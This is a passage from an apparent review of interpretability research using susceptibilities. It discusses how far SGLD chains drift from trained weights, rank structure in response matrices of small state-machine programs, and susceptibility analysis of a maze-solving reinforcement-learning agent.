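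For 43 pairs of circuit components, the researchers also measured how much a small change to one component alters the model's response to a small change in the other. They compared this with the part of the pair's joint ablation effect that the separate responses don't explain. Across checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh sets of strings, against about 0.05 for control pairs matched by component type and distance between layers. The difference appeared each time, but a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in the ranks, so pairwise measurements of this kind would be a poor guide to which components interact.

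These tests measure how sensitive the model is to single components and pairs. Ji and colleagues didn't build a response matrix over different kinds of text, group the components, or try to recover the 26-component circuit from geometry. The Fisher trace also tracked ablation almost as well outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56), so an analyst couldn't use the strength of this agreement to identify the circuit's components. Whether a module found from response patterns would match the circuit remains untested.

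### How far the sampler moves the weights

The study's most serious warning about susceptibilities concerns SGLD, the sampler that supplies the nearby weight settings. Ji and colleagues counted a setting as nearby only if the model's predictions stayed almost the same: the KL divergence could be at most 0.02, and the loss and accuracy could change by at most 0.1 and two percentage points, respectively. They then ran SGLD with standard settings on the whole model and on five single components, at four checkpoints.

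| SGLD settings | Final distance from the trained weights, relative to typical weight size | Chains that ended inside the region | Final loss when sampling the whole trained model (originally 1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong pull towards the trained weights | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Most of the weights' movement came from the random noise. After s updates with step size ε, noise alone moves each weight by about √(εs). With 160 updates and a step size of 0.00001, that is 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight.

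The loss of 0.81 shows a second problem. The chain had moved far away, but the gradient had also adapted the model to the sample of brackets, so it did better on them than the trained model did. As a result, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions at every standard setting. A true LLC can't be negative, so the trained weights were evidently not a minimum for these data.

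A stronger pull doesn't solve this. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size would require a γ of around 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on the chain, and the sampler just adds random noise to the trained weights. In Gordon and colleagues' study, such noise-only sampling missed some of the finer distinctions between clusters.

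Susceptibilities are covariances over the same kind of chain. Baker and colleagues' settings let an unconstrained weight vary by about 0.06, which would be more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. If chains in other large models also move this far from the trained weights, their susceptibilities describe a range of substantially altered models, and we can't assume that the trained model has the same patterns.

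Such estimates can still be useful. SGLD responses ranked the components of Pythia-1B much more consistently across artificial and natural text than ablation did, even though the responses came from chains outside the region. They also correlated with the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, at 0.46 after adjusting for the loss, weight size and training step. None of the local measures tracked that ability. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so a slow trend may explain most of the 0.46. Wang and colleagues also used susceptibilities to reduce bias in a reward model with 9 billion parameters, a practical success that doesn't depend on what the chains were measuring.

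Ji and colleagues didn't rerun any published susceptibility study, so it is still unknown how far the chains in those studies moved. Researchers could easily answer this by reporting the distance travelled and the change in predictions with every set of susceptibilities.

They solved this by drawing small random changes directly, discarding any that altered the predictions too much, and calculating the Fisher information without a chain. Inside the region, the loss was very nearly quadratic. Even at c = 10,000, the non-quadratic part typically contributed about 0.03% of the LLC estimate. So near the trained weights, on this task, singular learning theory added almost no information beyond the Fisher matrix. If the same is true of losses on single tokens, susceptibilities could perhaps also be calculated from curvature alone, which would avoid the sampling problem.

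### Programs that researchers can read

Even a well-tested circuit in a language model is a hypothesis about what the model does. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Interpretability for Turing Machines* by studying small programs whose every step is visible.

Each program reads a string made only of As and Bs or only of 0s and 1s, and accepts it if it contains an A or a 0. The program has a starting state, two intermediate states, an accepting state and a rejecting state. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. To define a loss, the researchers made the table noisy, so that each entry gives probabilities for the next state. They estimated how each of the 15 table entries responds when one of 28 short strings becomes more common, which gives a 28-by-15 response matrix for every program.

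About 30.5 billion tables are possible, and 18,980,499 of them handle all 28 strings correctly. Many of these differ only in entries that the program never uses. Setting those entries to a default left 38,019 distinct programs.

Some programs keep accepted and rejected strings apart. For example, every accepted string might pass only through intermediate state 1, and every rejected string only through state 2. Snikkers and colleagues proved that this separation leaves a mark on the matrix. Consider the entries for state 1 and the strings that never visit it. Changing these entries alone can't affect the loss on those strings. The susceptibility of entry C to string x then reduces to

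χ = m_C a_x + k_C,

where a_x is the average loss on x when every entry varies, m_C is the average of φ_C, and k_C is the same for every string. Each column of this block is therefore a mixture of just two patterns, the list of a_x values and a constant, so the block has a rank of at most 2.

The formula also shows that an entry can have a nonzero susceptibility to a string it has no effect on. The all-weights term, m_C a_x, also appears in every column of a language model's response matrix, so a head could seem to respond to a kind of text it does not help process.

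The researchers then checked the ranks in all 38,019 programs. For each of the four ways to assign the two intermediate states to the accepting and rejecting sides, they examined the two blocks that pair one side's strings with the other side's states. Every program that keeps its strings apart had an assignment in which both blocks had a rank of at most 2, and no other program did. The theorem guarantees such an assignment for programs that keep their strings apart, but it doesn't rule one out for the others, so that part of the result is an empirical finding about these programs.

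The study also tested for symmetry between symbols. Some programs treat A exactly like 0 and B like 1. In these programs, swapping the symbols should leave the response matrix unchanged once the researcher reorders its rows and columns to match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch in five example programs was between 0.005 and 0.04 when the program had the symmetry and between 0.19 and 0.30 when it didn't.

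Finally, Snikkers and colleagues treated each program's whole response matrix as one data point and ran PCA across the programs. PC1 correlated at −0.97 with a measure of how much accepted and rejected strings share states, and at 0.84 with how long the programs take to decide. So the largest difference between the matrices corresponded to a real difference between the algorithms.

This is the cleanest evidence that susceptibilities can contain information about internal structure, because every program gives the same answers on the 28 strings. But the tests didn't require anyone to discover that structure. For the rank test, the researchers had to know which strings the program accepts and which property to look for, and they could try all four possible assignments. A language model has far too many possible groupings to try each one.

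PCA across thousands of programs also differs from grouping the components of one model. Some of the finer distinctions depended on human judgement, because the researchers used UMAP plots and trial and error to find the rules that explain the smaller clusters. Some of those clusters became visible only at an inverse temperature of 1,000 instead of the usual 30.

### A mouse looking for cheese

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose computations nobody had worked out in advance. They interpreted its susceptibilities, then tested those interpretations by other means.

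The network controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid and gets a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. It has six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image, two fully connected layers, and a layer that chooses the move. The researchers replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the network's expected reward and the best possible reward. A component's susceptibility measures its response when one starting position becomes more common. The researchers found groups of inputs, like the clusters in Pythia-14M.

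In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training games and could be anywhere in the rest. Training usually went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, then it headed for the corner, and finally it headed for the cheese wherever it was.

Even in the first phase, a few starting positions stood out. In these, the cheese was one step from the corner and the mouse was on the top row or in the left column. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these positions help the network reach the third phase, so they removed them from training. The share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. When they instead removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner, the share was 89.0%.

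The prediction succeeded, but its success may have a simple explanation. A mouse that heads for the corner from one of these positions ends up next to the cheese, so a single different move earns the reward. In the mirror-image positions, the same mouse moves away from the cheese. A better control would remove other positions that leave the mouse close to the cheese.

The second test used networks trained with the cheese anywhere on the grid, where no direction should be special. Yet early in training, one or two of the four directions stood out in the susceptibilities in 80 of 101 runs, and the directions varied between runs. In one run, for example, positions with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese might stand out. The researchers took this to mean that the network handles those positions with a simpler, more specialised computation, and predicted that this computation would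 be harder to disrupt.

To test this, they used activation steering. They recorded a layer's activations with the cheese on one side of the mouse and then on the other. They added the difference to the original activations in increasing amounts until the mouse no longer preferred to move towards the cheese. In the second fully connected layer, the special directions took more steering than the others in 76% of the 79 runs they could measure (t = 6.67). The prediction also held in the other fully connected layer and the third convolutional block. The second convolutional block showed no clear difference, and the first showed the reverse effect.

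Steering uses activations and susceptibilities use changes to the weights, so their agreement is good evidence that the special directions are real. Another of the study's checks is less independent, because it compares susceptibilities with the average regret for each direction, and both came from SGLD samples. Their rank correlations early in the third phase were 0.77 and 0.87.

Several other results didn't fit the interpretation:

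- **Directions that the susceptibilities missed.** When half the training games had the cheese in the corner, positions to the right of or below the cheese were harder to steer in nearly all runs. The average difference was 0.25 in runs where the susceptibilities had singled out these directions, but it was still 0.17 in the others.
- **A prediction with the wrong sign.** If this difference were left over from the corner-seeking phase, networks that skipped the phase should show less of it. They showed more, at 0.19 compared with 0.11.
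- **No clear result from changing the data.** The researchers tried to use the clusters to choose new training data, as in *Patterning*, but didn't get results clear enough to pursue.

The susceptibilities also stopped showing the special directions too soon. When the cheese could be anywhere on the grid, the susceptibility criterion picked out a direction in most runs early in training but in only 2 of 97 at the end. Elliott and colleagues had expected this because they thought the network was gradually replacing its two computations with one. But the directions picked out early were still harder to steer at the end, and by a larger margin than before (0.127 against 0.076). A difference inside the network may therefore remain after the group disappears from the response patterns.
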